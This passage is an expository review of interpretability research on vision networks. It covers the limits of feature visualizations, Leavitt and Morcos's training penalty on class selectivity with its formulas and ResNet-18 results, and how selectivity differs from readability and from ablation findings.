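Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what can be inferred from a visualization alone. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and we know only which image produces 1 and which produces 0. Predicting 0.5 for every image can't be wrong by more than 0.5. They show that for neural networks in general, no method based on these two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error, because very different networks can have the same two extreme images.

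However, a guarantee has to cover every possible network, and the extremes may be more informative in trained ones. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study did much better than chance with visualizations, which would be surprising if the extremes were as uninformative in practice as in the worst case.

Someone who can alter a network can also make its visualizations misleading. For these reasons, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest what a neuron detects and other methods, including real photographs, to confirm it.

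### Training networks with less selective neurons

Being able to read a neuron doesn't show that the network needs neurons of that kind. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied this question for class selectivity, meaning how much more a neuron responds to one class than to the others. They measured it as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

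where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the other classes. A neuron with averages of 6 and 2 has an index of 4/8, or 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for one that responds only to a single class.

They then added the index to the error that training tries to reduce:

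$$E = -\log p_{\text{correct}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

Here $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and $\overline{SI}$ is the average index over the network's neurons, apart from those in the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ makes selectivity costly, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting. These are the averages for a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

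| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as at 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| 5 | – | About 25% |

Reducing selectivity by more than a third improved accuracy by 2 points, and reducing it by two thirds did no harm. Accuracy began to fall when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Even the smallest increase in selectivity above the ordinary level lowered accuracy. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, reducing selectivity didn't improve accuracy, but the researchers could cut it by a factor of 20 while lowering accuracy by only about 2 points.

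The networks might have avoided the penalty by moving information from single neurons to combinations of them. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity. In most layers, these too became less selective as the penalty increased, but in the last two convolutional layers they stayed about as selective as before. So in the late layers, some of the selectivity may have moved from single neurons to combinations.

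### Selective neurons and readable neurons are different things

The index measures how strongly a neuron favours one class over the rest, which is different from how interpretable it is, so these results don't show that interpretable neurons are useless or harmful. Two invented neurons in a network with 1,000 classes illustrate the difference. Each has an average activation of 5 for the classes it responds to and 0.5 for the others. One responds to all 120 breeds of dog. Its average for the classes other than its favourite is 1.04, so its index is 0.66. The other responds to five classes of cat and ten classes of car, which makes it harder to interpret, but its average for the classes other than its favourite is only 0.56, so its index is higher, at 0.80.

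The dog neuron is much easier to describe, yet it has the lower index. A neuron for water or snow could score lower still, because photographs of many classes contain them. A penalty on selectivity might therefore lead a network to share readable features among classes. Leavitt and Morcos didn't test whether people could interpret the neurons of their less selective networks.

In 2018, Morcos and others removed single neurons and found that networks with more selective neurons did no better, and sometimes worse, on new photographs. Zhou and colleagues replied with the ablations that showed severe losses in a few classes. According to Leavitt and Morcos, the class that loses accuracy isn't always the one the neuron is most selective for, and other classes often improve enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

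Removing whole groups of neurons has similarly uneven effects. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10 or 25 per cent of the filters in individual layers of the 19-layer classifier VGG-19. Some classes lost much more accuracy than average, and a few gained accuracy, possibly because the removed neurons had been adding evidence for a competing class.

Leavitt and Morcos consider ablation a poor test of whether selectivity matters, partly because other neurons can make up for the loss and because the rest of the network developed with the neuron in place. Their penalty avoids both problems by changing the neurons during training.

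But the results are compatible, because the two kinds of experiment test different things. A trained network can depend heavily on its snow neuron to recognise ski resorts, even if a network trained differently could recognise them just as well without one. To explain why a particular classifier made a mistake, it is more useful to know which neurons that classifier depends on than whether another could do without them.

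To find out whether readable neurons help or hinder a network, researchers would have to raise and lower readability during training, as Leavitt and Morcos did with selectivity. Zimmermann and colleagues hope to make this possible by finding a version of their score that training can optimise directly. But such training might only produce neurons whose strong and weak examples are easy to tell apart, unless it also controlled for category.
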